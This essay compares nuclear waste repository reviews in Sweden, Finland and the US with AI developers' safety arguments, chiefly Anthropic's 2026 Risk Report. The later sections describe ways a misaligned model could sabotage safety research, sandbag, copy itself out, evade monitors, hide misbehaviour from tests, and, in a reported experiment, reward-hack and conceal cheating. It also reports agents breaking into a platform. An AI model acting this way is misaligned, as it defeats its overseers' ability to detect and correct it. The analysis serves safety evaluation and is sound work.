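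They also accepted SKB's upper bound on the corrosion, which holds even if the reaction is real. Hydrogen can escape only slowly through the clay, so SKB estimated that the reaction would remove about 1 millimeter of the 50-millimeter shell in a million years. Scully and Hicks concluded that sulfide was a much more serious threat and that researchers should concentrate on it.

### The court's objections

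Swedish law requires two reviews of a repository. The Radiation Safety Authority applies the nuclear legislation, and a court applies the Environmental Code. Both advise the government, which decides. The host municipality has a veto.

Both bodies reported on January 23, 2018. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Pronouncement on licence applications for permission to develop facilities for final management* (2018) recommended approval. The Land and Environment Court (2018) accepted the site and found the uncertainties about the rock and clay small enough, but it wanted more evidence about the canister. It listed five problems:

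- corrosion in oxygen-free water
- pitting, in which sulfide eats small holes in the copper while most of the surface stays intact
- stress corrosion cracking, in which sulfide and tension together open a crack
- hydrogen embrittlement, in which absorbed hydrogen makes the metal brittle
- the effect of the waste's radiation on pitting, cracking and embrittlement

The court was also concerned that a "sauna effect" could make pitting and cracking worse. Heat from the canister evaporates water in the hole, and if more groundwater keeps flowing in, the salt left behind might build up against the copper.

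The court collected the uncertainties raised by everyone in the case, including SKB's opponents, and checked which of them SKB had included in its risk calculation. It then asked whether the remaining ones could push the risk over the limit. Because SKB's calculated risk was well below the limit, the court was willing to accept some additional uncertainty. It dismissed several omissions about the rock as minor, but those about the canister were serious enough that it could not conclude that SKB met the limit.

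The regulator had also identified unresolved questions about pitting, cracking and embrittlement, but thought SKB could answer them in the next phase of licensing. The court held that the evidence had to be complete when the government decided whether to permit the repository, so planned research could not count. The regulator and the court disagreed at least as much about when SKB had to answer these questions as about the answers.

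MKG, a Swedish environmental organization that opposed the application, saw other reasons for the split. Its *Translation into English of the Swedish Environmental Court's opinion* argues that the court used many scientific sources while the regulator relied on SKB's material, and that the regulator's main corrosion expert had not wanted to approve the application yet. The first claim is too strong, because the regulator also used outside experts and independent modeling. If the second is right, the regulator's single recommendation hid a disagreement that the government needed to know about.

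The court correctly reasoned that a risk calculation that leaves out an uncertainty cannot show that the uncertainty is small. But the court did not resolve the chemical questions, and it left SKB to decide which further investigations to do.

### What SKB's new evidence settled

SKB's managing director, Eva Halldén, conceded in *The Land and Environment Court's statement in the environmental licensing process* that the company had not fully answered the court's questions about the canister. SKB submitted a supplementary report in 2019. The table gives the report's main arguments and Scully and Hicks's assessment of them.

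| Problem | SKB's argument | Scully and Hicks's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-free water | At most about 1 millimeter of corrosion in a million years | Accepted |
| Sauna effect | Vapor condenses in the nearby clay, so little salt builds up | Reasonable, but SKB should explain the extra salt found near a heater in a Swiss field test |
| Pitting | The copper will not form the kind of film that pitting requires | Mostly accepted, but shallow pits remain unexplained |
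| Stress corrosion cracking | Cracks appeared only when sulfide arrived about 10,000 times faster than it would in the repository | Unlikely, but the tests could have missed very slow cracking |
| Hydrogen embrittlement | Hydrogen does not penetrate far into the copper | The usual form is no concern, but hydrogen might help a slow crack to grow |
| Radiation | It adds very little corrosion | Accepted |

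The objection about slow cracking is the most important in the table. In the usual test, a machine slowly stretches a copper bar in a sulfide solution until it breaks, often within 100 hours. A crack that grew by 50 nanometers a year would cross the 50-millimeter shell in a million years, but in 100 hours it would grow by only about half a nanometer, roughly the width of two copper atoms. The bar would break from stretching long before the crack was large enough to detect. Scully and Hicks recommended starting with copper that already has a crack and measuring the crack's growth over a long period.

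Szakálos reviewed the same report for the regulator with Christofer Leygraf, a corrosion scientist in Stockholm. In the same collection, they concluded that SKB had not answered any of the court's five points satisfactorily and that its whole safety analysis was untrustworthy. Szakálos was hardly neutral, since he had helped to start the dispute. Scully and Hicks had also been involved earlier, having reviewed SKB's corrosion work for the regulator in 2012. Scully and Hicks's conclusion about oxygen-free water is better supported because it rests on several failed replications and a bound. They partly agreed with the critics that the question of cracking was still open.

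The two sides also disagreed about field tests. In one test at SKB's underground laboratory at Äspö, heated copper tubes sit in clay for years. According to MKG, a package that SKB retrieved in 2006 after five years showed "unexpectedly high corrosion". SKB attributes this to oxygen trapped during installation, while MKG argues that oxygen in such tests disappears within weeks or months. A longer test can help to decide between these explanations. If trapped oxygen caused the corrosion, copper heated for 20 years should have corroded about as much as copper heated for five, but if water caused it, the corrosion should have continued. SKB retrieved two more packages in 2019 and again attributed the corrosion to trapped oxygen. The packages had run at different temperatures, which makes them harder to compare, and critics did not accept SKB's explanation.

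The Swedish government approved the repository on January 27, 2022. By then, the evidence that copper resists pure, oxygen-free water had become considerably stronger, but the evidence about very slow cracking had changed much less. The government left the remaining technical questions to the regulator's later reviews.

A Swedish court has since granted the environmental permit as well, according to GPS Daily's *Swedish court grants permit to build nuclear waste burial site*. Once the government has allowed a project, the court's remaining task is to issue the permit and set conditions, so the ruling does not mean that the judges changed their minds about copper.

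The court had also raised the problem of who would be responsible for the repository centuries after closure. SKB had not shown that it would still have the resources to act, and the host municipality, Östhammar, did not want the responsibility. In 2020 the Swedish parliament gave it to the state.

### Finland's operating license

Finland chose the same design and had no comparable court battle, but the review by its regulator, STUK, was also slow. According to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026), STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years supervising and assessing the project since 2000, equivalent to about ten people working full time.

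Posiva applied for an operating license on December 30, 2021. The responsible ministry wanted STUK's opinion by the end of 2023 but had to extend the deadline three times. At the second extension, in late 2024, STUK said Posiva "has not completed the materials necessary" for the assessment, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Licensing of Finnish repository further delayed*. STUK's *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility* (2025) adds that some of the material was inconsistent. STUK also saw signs of schedule pressure at Posiva, which could lead the company to proceed before fully taking the requirements into account. STUK had already put Posiva under closer supervision. Later in 2025, STUK had still not received most of the test-run reports for systems important to safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator on track for repository decision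 by year-end*.

Posiva also kept changing the design during the review. Most importantly, it replaced the clay in its original plans with another. A different clay may swell differently or let more water through, so evidence about the first clay does not automatically apply to the second. World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* reports that STUK still had to assess how the change affected long-term safety when it received its third extension. STUK had also found uncertainties in the safety case whose effects still needed analysis.

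On August 4, 2026, STUK concluded that the facility met the safety requirements for a license. It proposed several conditions, including an updated long-term safety case and additions to some of Posiva's plans, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026). On October 22, the government granted the license, which is valid through 2070 and lets Posiva dispose of spent fuel containing up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium, enough to fill about 3,300 canisters. Posiva must submit the updated safety case within ten years.

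Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) reported on November 30 that no spent fuel had gone underground and that disposal should start in the first half of 2027. Posiva gave no start date when it received the license. On August 26, it started drilling the first hole that will hold a canister, as World Nuclear News' *Drilling of deposition holes starts at Onkalo* (2026) reported, but it still has to finish its commissioning tests, and STUK has to inspect the facility.

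STUK's repeated requests for missing documents are good evidence that it checked Posiva's material and was willing to delay a national project over it. They are weaker evidence that Posiva's conclusion is right, because Posiva and STUK rely on much the same science. If neither knew about a reaction, STUK would not have requested documents on it.

### A technical review without a hearing

The US Department of Energy applied for a license for Yucca Mountain in June 2008. Nevada and other opponents filed objections, and licensing judges at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted about 300 of them for a hearing. In 2010 the Obama administration asked to withdraw the application on the grounds that the repository was not a workable option. It did not argue that the site was unsafe or the application flawed. The licensing judges refused the request, and the commissioners later split evenly over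 whether to overrule them. The hearing stopped in 2011 as money for the review was running out.

In 2013 the D.C. Circuit ordered the commission to continue for as long as its remaining funds allowed. Those funds were enough for the staff to finish its safety evaluation in January 2015. The staff found that the repository would meet the requirements for the period after closure, and it accepted most of the application's other technical parts. It did not recommend authorizing construction, partly because the department had not secured the necessary land and water rights.

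No opponent cross-examined the department's experts on these findings. The Swedish case suggests this gap is significant, because the court there heard the same dispute as the regulator and came to a different view of how serious it was. Some of the 300 objections would probably have failed, but nobody knows which. The political halt is not evidence that Yucca Mountain would leak.

### WIPP's renewals and the 2014 accident

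Congress requires the Department of Energy to apply for recertification of WIPP every five years for as long as the plant operates. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then checks whether WIPP still meets the 10,000-year release limits. The EPA renewed the certification in 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022. In each of the first two rounds, it made the department redo its calculations with changes.

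The renewals also bring in new facts. For example, the assumed drilling rate roughly doubled between the first application and the 2019 one. A single approval in 1998 would have left the lower rate in place.

On February 14, 2014, a drum of waste burst underground at WIPP. Workers at Los Alamos had packed it with a wheat-based cat litter to soak up liquid. The waste contained nitrate salts, which supply oxygen to a fire, and the litter served as fuel. The mixture heated until the drum's lid failed. The plant's ventilation system switched to filters, but some air leaked around them and carried a small amount of radioactive material to the surface. About 20 workers had slight internal contamination, and the plant placed no more waste underground for almost three years.

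Los Alamos packed the drum with an organic absorbent, as its written procedure called for, when it should have used a mineral one. WIPP's rules prohibited waste that could ignite, but the staff there relied on paperwork stating that the drum complied.

The accident was a serious operational failure. Several safeguards failed in succession, including the packing procedure, the checks on it and the seals around the filters. It happened only 15 years after the plant opened, while hundreds of people were working there.

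The accident matters much less for safety after closure. The radioactive material escaped through a ventilation shaft, which will be sealed by then. The long-term argument does not depend on intact drums, and it already assumes that drillers will bring some waste to the surface. The burst drum is also not evidence that water can pass through the salt.

The accident does, however, bear on one input to the long-term argument, the inventory of what the drums contain. The EPA's calculations start from this inventory, and the materials packed with the waste affect how much gas forms and how easily plutonium dissolves. If the records were wrong about one group of drums, they could be wrong about others. SKB's million-year assessment of KBS-3 has a similar weak point, because it assumes that all 6,000 canisters are tight when workers put them in place.

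### Approving a repository in stages

Each of these countries decides in stages. In Finland, STUK judged in its first appraisal that a decision in principle was "currently justified from the standpoint of safety" (Ruokola, *Posiva's application for a Decision in Principle concerning a disposal facility*). Parliament approved the project in principle in 2001, but STUK still wanted more work in several areas before Posiva applied to build the repository (*Joint Convention 2011 Finland*, 2011). The construction license followed in 2015 and the operating license in 2026. STUK still has to approve the start of disposal, and closure is not due until the 2120s.

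Staging lets a country learn from building a repository before it buries more waste. Posiva plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year, so fewer than 600 of the 3,300 canisters should be underground when the updated safety case is due. If STUK found a serious problem then, more than four-fifths of the canisters would still be at the surface.

But staged approval also makes it easy to postpone hard questions. Each stage adds spending, tunnels and public commitments that make it harder to refuse the next one. One way to prevent this is to refuse to count future research, as the Swedish court did. A less strict rule would let a question wait if the regulator sets a deadline and says in advance which answer would stop the project.

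Retrievability, the ability to take the waste out again, lets a country reverse its decision after burial. American rules require the Department of Energy to keep the waste at Yucca Mountain retrievable for 50 years after disposal begins. In a test at Äspö, SKB freed a full-size canister from swollen clay by washing the clay away with salt water. Retrieving waste is much easier while the tunnels are open, because once they are filled and sealed, workers would have to dig the repository out again.

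Keeping the tunnels open longer also has drawbacks. Open tunnels let in oxygen and draw groundwater towards them, and somebody has to pump, ventilate and guard them. If the society responsible for this work collapsed or lost interest, it would leave the repository unsealed, which is one of the dangers SKB analyzed.

The main limitation of retrieval is that someone has to notice a problem first. SKB expects to operate Forsmark for about 70 years. At a corrosion rate that would destroy a canister's copper shell in 100,000 years, the shell would lose about 35 micrometers in those 70 years, less than a thousandth of its thickness. Scientists could measure that loss by digging up a buried test sample, if there was one, but nothing would leak. Even in SKB's harshest corrosion calculation, the first canister fails after 48,000 years. Retrievability therefore helps with mistakes that show up early,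 such as a bad batch of welds, but gives almost no protection against slow failures. A safety case cannot rely on staged licensing or retrieval for the period after people stop monitoring the repository.

### What review depends on and what it can find

These reviews could be thorough partly because disposal could be delayed. The fuel stayed in storage pools for the almost eleven years between SKB's application and the government's approval. The design also stayed mostly the same, so an answer about the copper in 2019 still applied to the canister that SKB had described in 2011. When Posiva changed its clay, STUK had to reassess part of the case. If a design changed faster than reviewers could assess it, they would always be assessing an old version.

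Reviewers also needed the power to hold up a project and enough expertise to question the operator. The Finnish government could not grant a license without STUK's favorable opinion. In Sweden, the regulator could reproduce SKB's calculations itself. It also published its requests for information and SKB's replies, which gave opponents specific material to challenge.

Under these conditions, review can find faults such as a test too short to detect slow cracking or an uncertainty missing from the risk calculation. Software engineers can estimate how many faults reviewers have missed by comparing what two people find when they read a document independently. Suppose the first reader finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second reader found half of the faults the first reader found, so their 15 are probably about half of all the faults, which makes the total about 30.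 Together the two readers found 25, so about five remain.

The estimate assumes that all the faults are equally easy to find. It would not include a fault that no reader could recognize, such as an unknown reaction between copper and groundwater, because that fault would not affect the overlap.

A favorable review means that competent people, some of them hostile, looked for errors and found none serious enough to reject the argument. It cannot confirm that the canisters will last, because the evidence that would settle the question will not exist for tens of thousands of years.

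## What AI developers' safety arguments now claim

SKB defended nearly the same canister throughout a review that took almost eleven years, while AI developers have to defend models they may replace within months. Some of these developers now publish long arguments about the risks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one in August, the 186-page *Risk Report* (2026). The report considers three threats: misaligned models working inside important organizations, AI that automates research and development, and AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. The misalignment section has the most formal argument and comes closest to a repository's safety case.

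Anthropic's account of the risk is as of July 15, 2026, and its misalignment argument mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that is slightly more capable overall. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in capability.

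### What Anthropic counts as misalignment

Anthropic applies the word "misaligned" to individual computations rather than whole models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the definition. A computation is misaligned if it can influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for its models. The computation doesn't have to be observable, so hidden scheming counts even if the answer looks harmless.

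This part of the report does not cover unintentional mistakes, such as a model writing careless code that happens to disable a safety check, even though the damage could be serious. Mowshowitz objects to the exclusion because he thinks much of the harm in a recent incident at OpenAI was incidental to what the models were trying to do.

Anthropic has no way to measure misalignment directly, as SKB can measure the thickness of a copper shell, so it has to infer misalignment from what models write and do.

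### Eight pathways and a formula

Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could help to cause a catastrophe:

- holding back effort across safety research, known as sandbagging
- undermining particular pieces of safety research
- hiding weaknesses in code for later misaligned models to use
- tampering with the data that will train later models
- copying itself to outside computers and operating there
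- running unnoticed inside Anthropic's own systems
- undermining research at other large AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

The eight listed pathways serve the same purpose as a repository's scenarios, because Anthropic assesses them and argues that they are enough. In the pathways that involve code and training data, the harm might appear only in a later model, after Anthropic has retired the model that caused it.

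Anthropic then sets aside two parts of the total risk and argues separately that both are low. The first is misalignment that a person or an AI system creates on purpose, and the second is harm through any pathway not on the list. The remaining risk comes from misalignment that arises by accident in training and does harm through one of the eight pathways.

Some of this misalignment is known, meaning that Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive or context-dependent. Pervasive misalignment affects a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, Anthropic uses the formula

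expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Mowshowitz points out that the formula is true by definition, but he doubts that anyone can measure its terms. Sweden's risk limit has a similar form, but the Swedish regulator has a measured conversion from radiation dose in sieverts to cancer risk. Anthropic mostly describes the terms with words such as "low" and "somewhat likely".

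### The claim about covert capabilities

The first of the argument's eight main claims is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. The table shows how the argument would weaken if that claim were false.

| Claim | Anthropic's conclusion | Effect if models can act covertly |
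|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong covert capabilities are unlikely | The claim is false |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The misbehavior people have seen may understate the problem |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | A clean record is much weaker evidence |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | A clean record is weaker evidence here too |
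| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitors may miss every attempt |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Monitors may miss every attempt |
| 7 | The list of pathways is sufficient | The list stays the same, but the case that each pathway is low-risk weakens |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Reviewers may miss a flaw that someone planted |

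The dependence is strongest for Claims 3 and 4, which Anthropic bases largely on not having found anything. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that tests would detect such a model nine times out of ten. If the tests find nothing, the probability falls to about 1.1 percent. If the model can hide well enough that tests would detect it only one time in ten, the same result lowers the probability only to 9.1 percent.

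According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Its evidence for Claim 1 is that models perform poorly at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at misbehaving only on selected occasions.

Most of this evidence comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize a test and do badly on purpose, so the argument is partly circular. The circularity matters less if covert ability grows gradually, because weaker models would then have shown signs of it before they could hide them. But one limitation Anthropic lists is that capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so.

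### Earlier models and deliberately misaligned ones

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence, much like the multi-legged arguments that software engineers use. It found no severe pervasive misalignment in its earlier models, which it trained in similar ways to the current ones. When its researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave broadly, the misbehavior was not subtle. It also examined the training of the current models for anything likely to have produced such misalignment. Finally, it ran an alignment assessment, which tests and investigates how the models behave.

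Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on the evidence from earlier models and from the alignment assessment, and only "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two lines of evidence. Taking all four together, it concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

That step is reasonable if the four lines could fail for different reasons, but the record of earlier models and the alignment assessment both depend on misalignment being observable. A model that could hide its misalignment would make both unreliable, so the second line adds much less than an independent one would.

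The earlier models serve roughly as natural analogues, since Anthropic uses their known history to judge systems with a much shorter record. The deliberately misaligned models are closer to SKB's "what if" cases. Anthropic became less confident in that evidence after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July.

Another experiment in the report shows why a deliberately misaligned model can be hard to interpret. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek a high score by any means, including cheating, called reward hacking. The resulting model cheated more often when it had some idea of a score or a grader. When the researchers told it that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the evidence. On one set of coding tasks, it cheated significantly less when the researchers described the task as a test for cheating, but the description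 made little difference to the model before this training. In settings with no grader, the trained model still looked fairly well aligned.

So the researchers had created misalignment that depended on context, and an openly labeled test made it look smaller. They knew what to look for because they had put it there, an advantage that an assessor of an unfamiliar model does not have.

Mowshowitz also doubts that the alignment assessment is as informative as Anthropic thinks. A dangerously misaligned model would have more reason than a harmless one to behave well when it recognizes a test. Developers also know what the assessment measures and may gradually train models to do well on it. A Claude model raised a similar concern when Anthropic asked it to review the report.

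### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic uses weaker versions of the same arguments and adds one about capability. A model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, and Anthropic thinks current models are not capable enough to do so. This argument will stop holding as models improve, even if their behavior stays the same.

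"Context-dependent" misbehavior could still be common because, as Mowshowitz points out, the context might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model would pass every test it recognized, but nearly all of its ordinary work would meet the condition for misbehaving. The context might also be an unusually good opportunity that no test offers.

### The chance of catching at least one attempt

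Claim 5 concerns what happens if a model does try to cause harm. For reversible harm other than widespread sandbagging, Anthropic argues that the model would probably have to make many attempts, and that many of these would occur where Anthropic monitors its models. It argues that it would probably detect at least one attempt and would then probably be able to respond.

Suppose Anthropic has a 10 percent chance of detecting each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of missing all 50 attempts is then

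0.9^50 ≈ 0.005

or about half a percent. Fairly weak monitoring can therefore work well against a model that keeps trying. But if the model needs only two attempts, the chance of missing both is 81 percent. If all 50 attempts use the same blind spot, the number of attempts makes no difference. The steps also multiply. If each of the four has a 90 percent chance of holding once the previous one has held, the whole chain holds only about 66 percent of the time.

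Mowshowitz is skeptical of this argument. He says a warning might not lead to action unless the serious misbehavior looked different from the milder kinds that Anthropic already sees and tolerates. He also points out that Anthropic did not notice that some of its test models had access to the open internet until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Anthropic treats other kinds of harm separately. It thinks widespread sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and that the company would probably notice and stop a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere or run unnoticed on its systems. It considers use by customers less dangerous than use by its own staff, partly because risky uses are less common among customers.

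Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. It relies mostly on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Mowshowitz considers even "somewhat likely" too optimistic, because pervasive misalignment could remain unknown only if Anthropic had already missed it many times.

### Whether eight pathways are enough

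To argue that its list of pathways is sufficient, Anthropic relies mainly on having thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to a catastrophe. For each pathway, it then argues that the harm is unlikely or that it would catch the problem in time. SKB also relied on expert judgment, but it checked its list against those of ten repository projects and worked backward from each way a canister could fail.

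Mowshowitz argues that ruling out eight pathways does not rule out others. Anthropic designed its safeguards with these eight in mind, so its success against them might not predict how well it would handle a ninth. A better test would use a pathway the designers had not considered.

Anthropic's argument that deliberately engineered misalignment is unlikely is also fairly brief. The company argues that inserting an effective flaw undetected would be difficult, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. But Mowshowitz notes that someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause far more harm than they intended.

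Anthropic names four limitations of its own argument. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, they might recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than the company expects. These admissions are useful because each concerns a premise the argument needs.

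### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of the overall misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents and its greater uncertainty, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The incidents contributed to the higher rating because they gave Anthropic reason to doubt its general understanding of its models, though they had little to do with the eight pathways.

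A rating of "very low" for the total risk would have been hard to defend anyway, because the total includes the risk from engineered misalignment, which Anthropic rates as "low". Mowshowitz leans towards "medium" and knows of no strict definition that separates the three ratings. The Swedish limit is a number, one in a million, so a calculated risk can be compared with it directly, although the limit may be difficult to apply after 100,000 years.

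Anthropic also sets its own thresholds, and in the same report it changed those for automated research and for chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz finds the new research wording acceptable but thinks the weapons wording covers too few routes to harm. He also expects AI developers to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Repository operators cannot change their limit on their own, because a regulator sets it.

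### METR's reviews

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, has reviewed several of these documents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change any conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that the reviewers questioned the report's methodology.

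Reviewers who see only the report can check its logic, such as whether Claim 3 would follow if Claim 1 were true. They cannot search the records of model behavior, on which Claim 1 depends, for anything Anthropic missed. The Swedish regulator, by comparison, tried to reproduce SKB's dose calculations.

METR has examined other parts of Anthropic's work in more depth. For its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR saw an unredacted report and other materials. It found the evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear but thought more analysis would help in some places.

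METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. Anthropic's case relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, a small sample of people with a stake in the answer.

For the August version of that section, Anthropic gave METR a private copy of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but doubted Anthropic's judgment about its early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

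METR's access still depends on agreement with Anthropic. For the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic agreed to let METR examine a wide range of transcripts and speak to employees for an initial eight weeks. Posiva, by contrast, had to supply what STUK asked for to get a license.

### OpenAI's guidelines

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and does not yet describe its own documents as equal to a repository's safety case. It expects safety cases to be harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity. It still wants structured safety documents before any of its most advanced reinforcement learning continues. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and learns from the scores it receives.

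OpenAI's starting point differs from Anthropic's, because OpenAI wants the safety argument before training goes ahead, when the model does not fully exist yet. A developer could instead wait until release to make its case, much as a repository operator needs approval before burying waste.

OpenAI's guidelines cover how to train models to behave as intended, how to contain them and how to monitor them. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the safety argument is checked. A team member who did not write the argument prepares a dissenting report that looks for gaps, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the argument, and any one of them can stop the training run. Auditors must have enough access to check the evidence. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new finding could invalidate the argument.

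The written dissent is a good idea because it makes looking for objections part of somebody's job. However, everyone with veto power works for OpenAI, so they face the same commercial pressure as the people whose work they judge. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and then to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

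### Google DeepMind's inability case

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a narrower argument, called a scheming inability safety case. Scheming means knowingly and covertly pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend. They argued that a model can do serious harm this way only if it can get around oversight and understands enough about itself and its surroundings to plan.

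They wrote five tests for the first ability and eleven for the second. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming in real use. None of the leading models they tested showed a worrying level of either ability.

This argument resembles Anthropic's Claim 1. It has a practical advantage over arguments about a model's aims, because a developer that can show a model is unable to scheme successfully does not need to know whether it would scheme. But the tests must be easier than real scheming, so that failing them is evidence that the model could not scheme successfully, and the model must perform to the best of its ability on them.

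An inability argument also goes out of date when models improve. An outside review of the case called for stated validity limits, which are the conditions under which a safety case applies, and for triggers for reassessment. For instance, a developer could say that a case covers one model with a given set of tools and lapses if the model passes any of the tests. Without such conditions, a reader cannot tell whether the case still applies after the model gains a longer memory or access to new software.

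### Borrowing from safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineering specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize how AI research has borrowed the safety case from safety-critical industries. They want to rethink the foundations of safety cases for AI, and they define a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context.

Each part of that definition is hard to meet for a general-purpose model. SKB's context was one site, one type of waste and one design, whereas people use the same AI model to write software, answer medical questions and run other programs. Someone must also decide what counts as "acceptably safe", as regulators did for Forsmark and Yucca Mountain before they judged the operator's evidence. A defensible argument needs critics who can examine its evidence, and METR could do this for only some of Anthropic's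 claims.

The critique does not imply that developers should stop writing these documents. Because Anthropic divided its argument into numbered claims, Mowshowitz could say exactly which ones he rejected. He would have had much less to dispute if Anthropic had given only a general assurance that a model had passed its tests.

### Which models and periods the documents cover

In its first report of this kind, a pilot, Anthropic (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 mainly on evidence up to August 20 of that year and stated the conditions under which the conclusion would extend to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, and both were already on the market when METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared in late October.

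The limits let readers see that the argument did not cover the new models. They also show how soon such an argument can stop being useful. The August 2026 report had a similar gap, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the coverage date.

| Document | Models | Uses | Date of the evidence | Claim about the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 pilot | Claude Opus 4 and similar later models | Inside and outside Anthropic | Mainly to August 20, 2025 | Extends to models that meet its conditions |
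| Anthropic's August 2026 report, on misalignment | Mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Inside and outside Anthropic | July 15, 2026 | Covers present models, including harm they could do through later ones |
| OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines | No particular model | Advanced training runs | Each run needs its own | None, though new findings can reopen a case |
| Google DeepMind's inability case | Leading models tested by 2025 | Real use in general | When the researchers ran the tests | None for more capable models |

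Even within these limits, the evidence may come from a different version of the model. Anthropic now reviews a model before its staff can use it widely, but most or all of the evidence at that stage comes from earlier versions saved during training. Anthropic first allowed only limited use of Model 2, in settings with better controls, which provided some evidence from the model itself before wider use.

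Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) began its sabotage argument with expectations based on earlier models and on training, followed by the alignment assessment. By August, most of that material had become support for Claim 3, and the claim about covert capabilities came first. The argument had changed substantially in six months, as had the models. None of its eight main claims is about whether a model that behaves well at the start of a long task will still do so weeks later.

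## How AI behavior changes during long use

A model's weights, the numbers learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. Its behavior can still change during a long run because each action depends on the context, which is everything the model reads before it acts, including its instructions, user messages and the results of its earlier actions. The context grows as an agent works, and the agent may also save notes or read what other agents have written. Its users, tools and tasks change too, and eventually the developer replaces the model itself. A safety claim about months of AI use would have to cover all these changes, just as SKB's claim had to cover corrosion, groundwater and ice.

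### Holding to a goal under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested goal drift by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent received a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then traded for 30 quarters while news articles and stakeholder emails pushed it towards profit, without explicitly telling it to change its goal. In other runs, the agent was given a profit goal and faced environmental pressure.

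The drift score compares each run with a run without pressure. If an agent put 80 percent of its budget into low-emission companies without pressure and 60 percent under pressure, the score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The tests covered four models from 2024, with 20 runs in each condition. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the scores were 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every model.

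In a harder test, the agents first pursued profit for up to 64 quarters as a step towards an environmental goal, then had to notice when to switch and sell their high-emission stocks. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, even after more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and only occasionally kept stocks it should have sold. By the rule of three, even 240 independent runs could not rule out a failure rate of just over 1 percent. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. All the models drifted more after a longer profit phase, and they were worse at selling old holdings than at choosing new ones.

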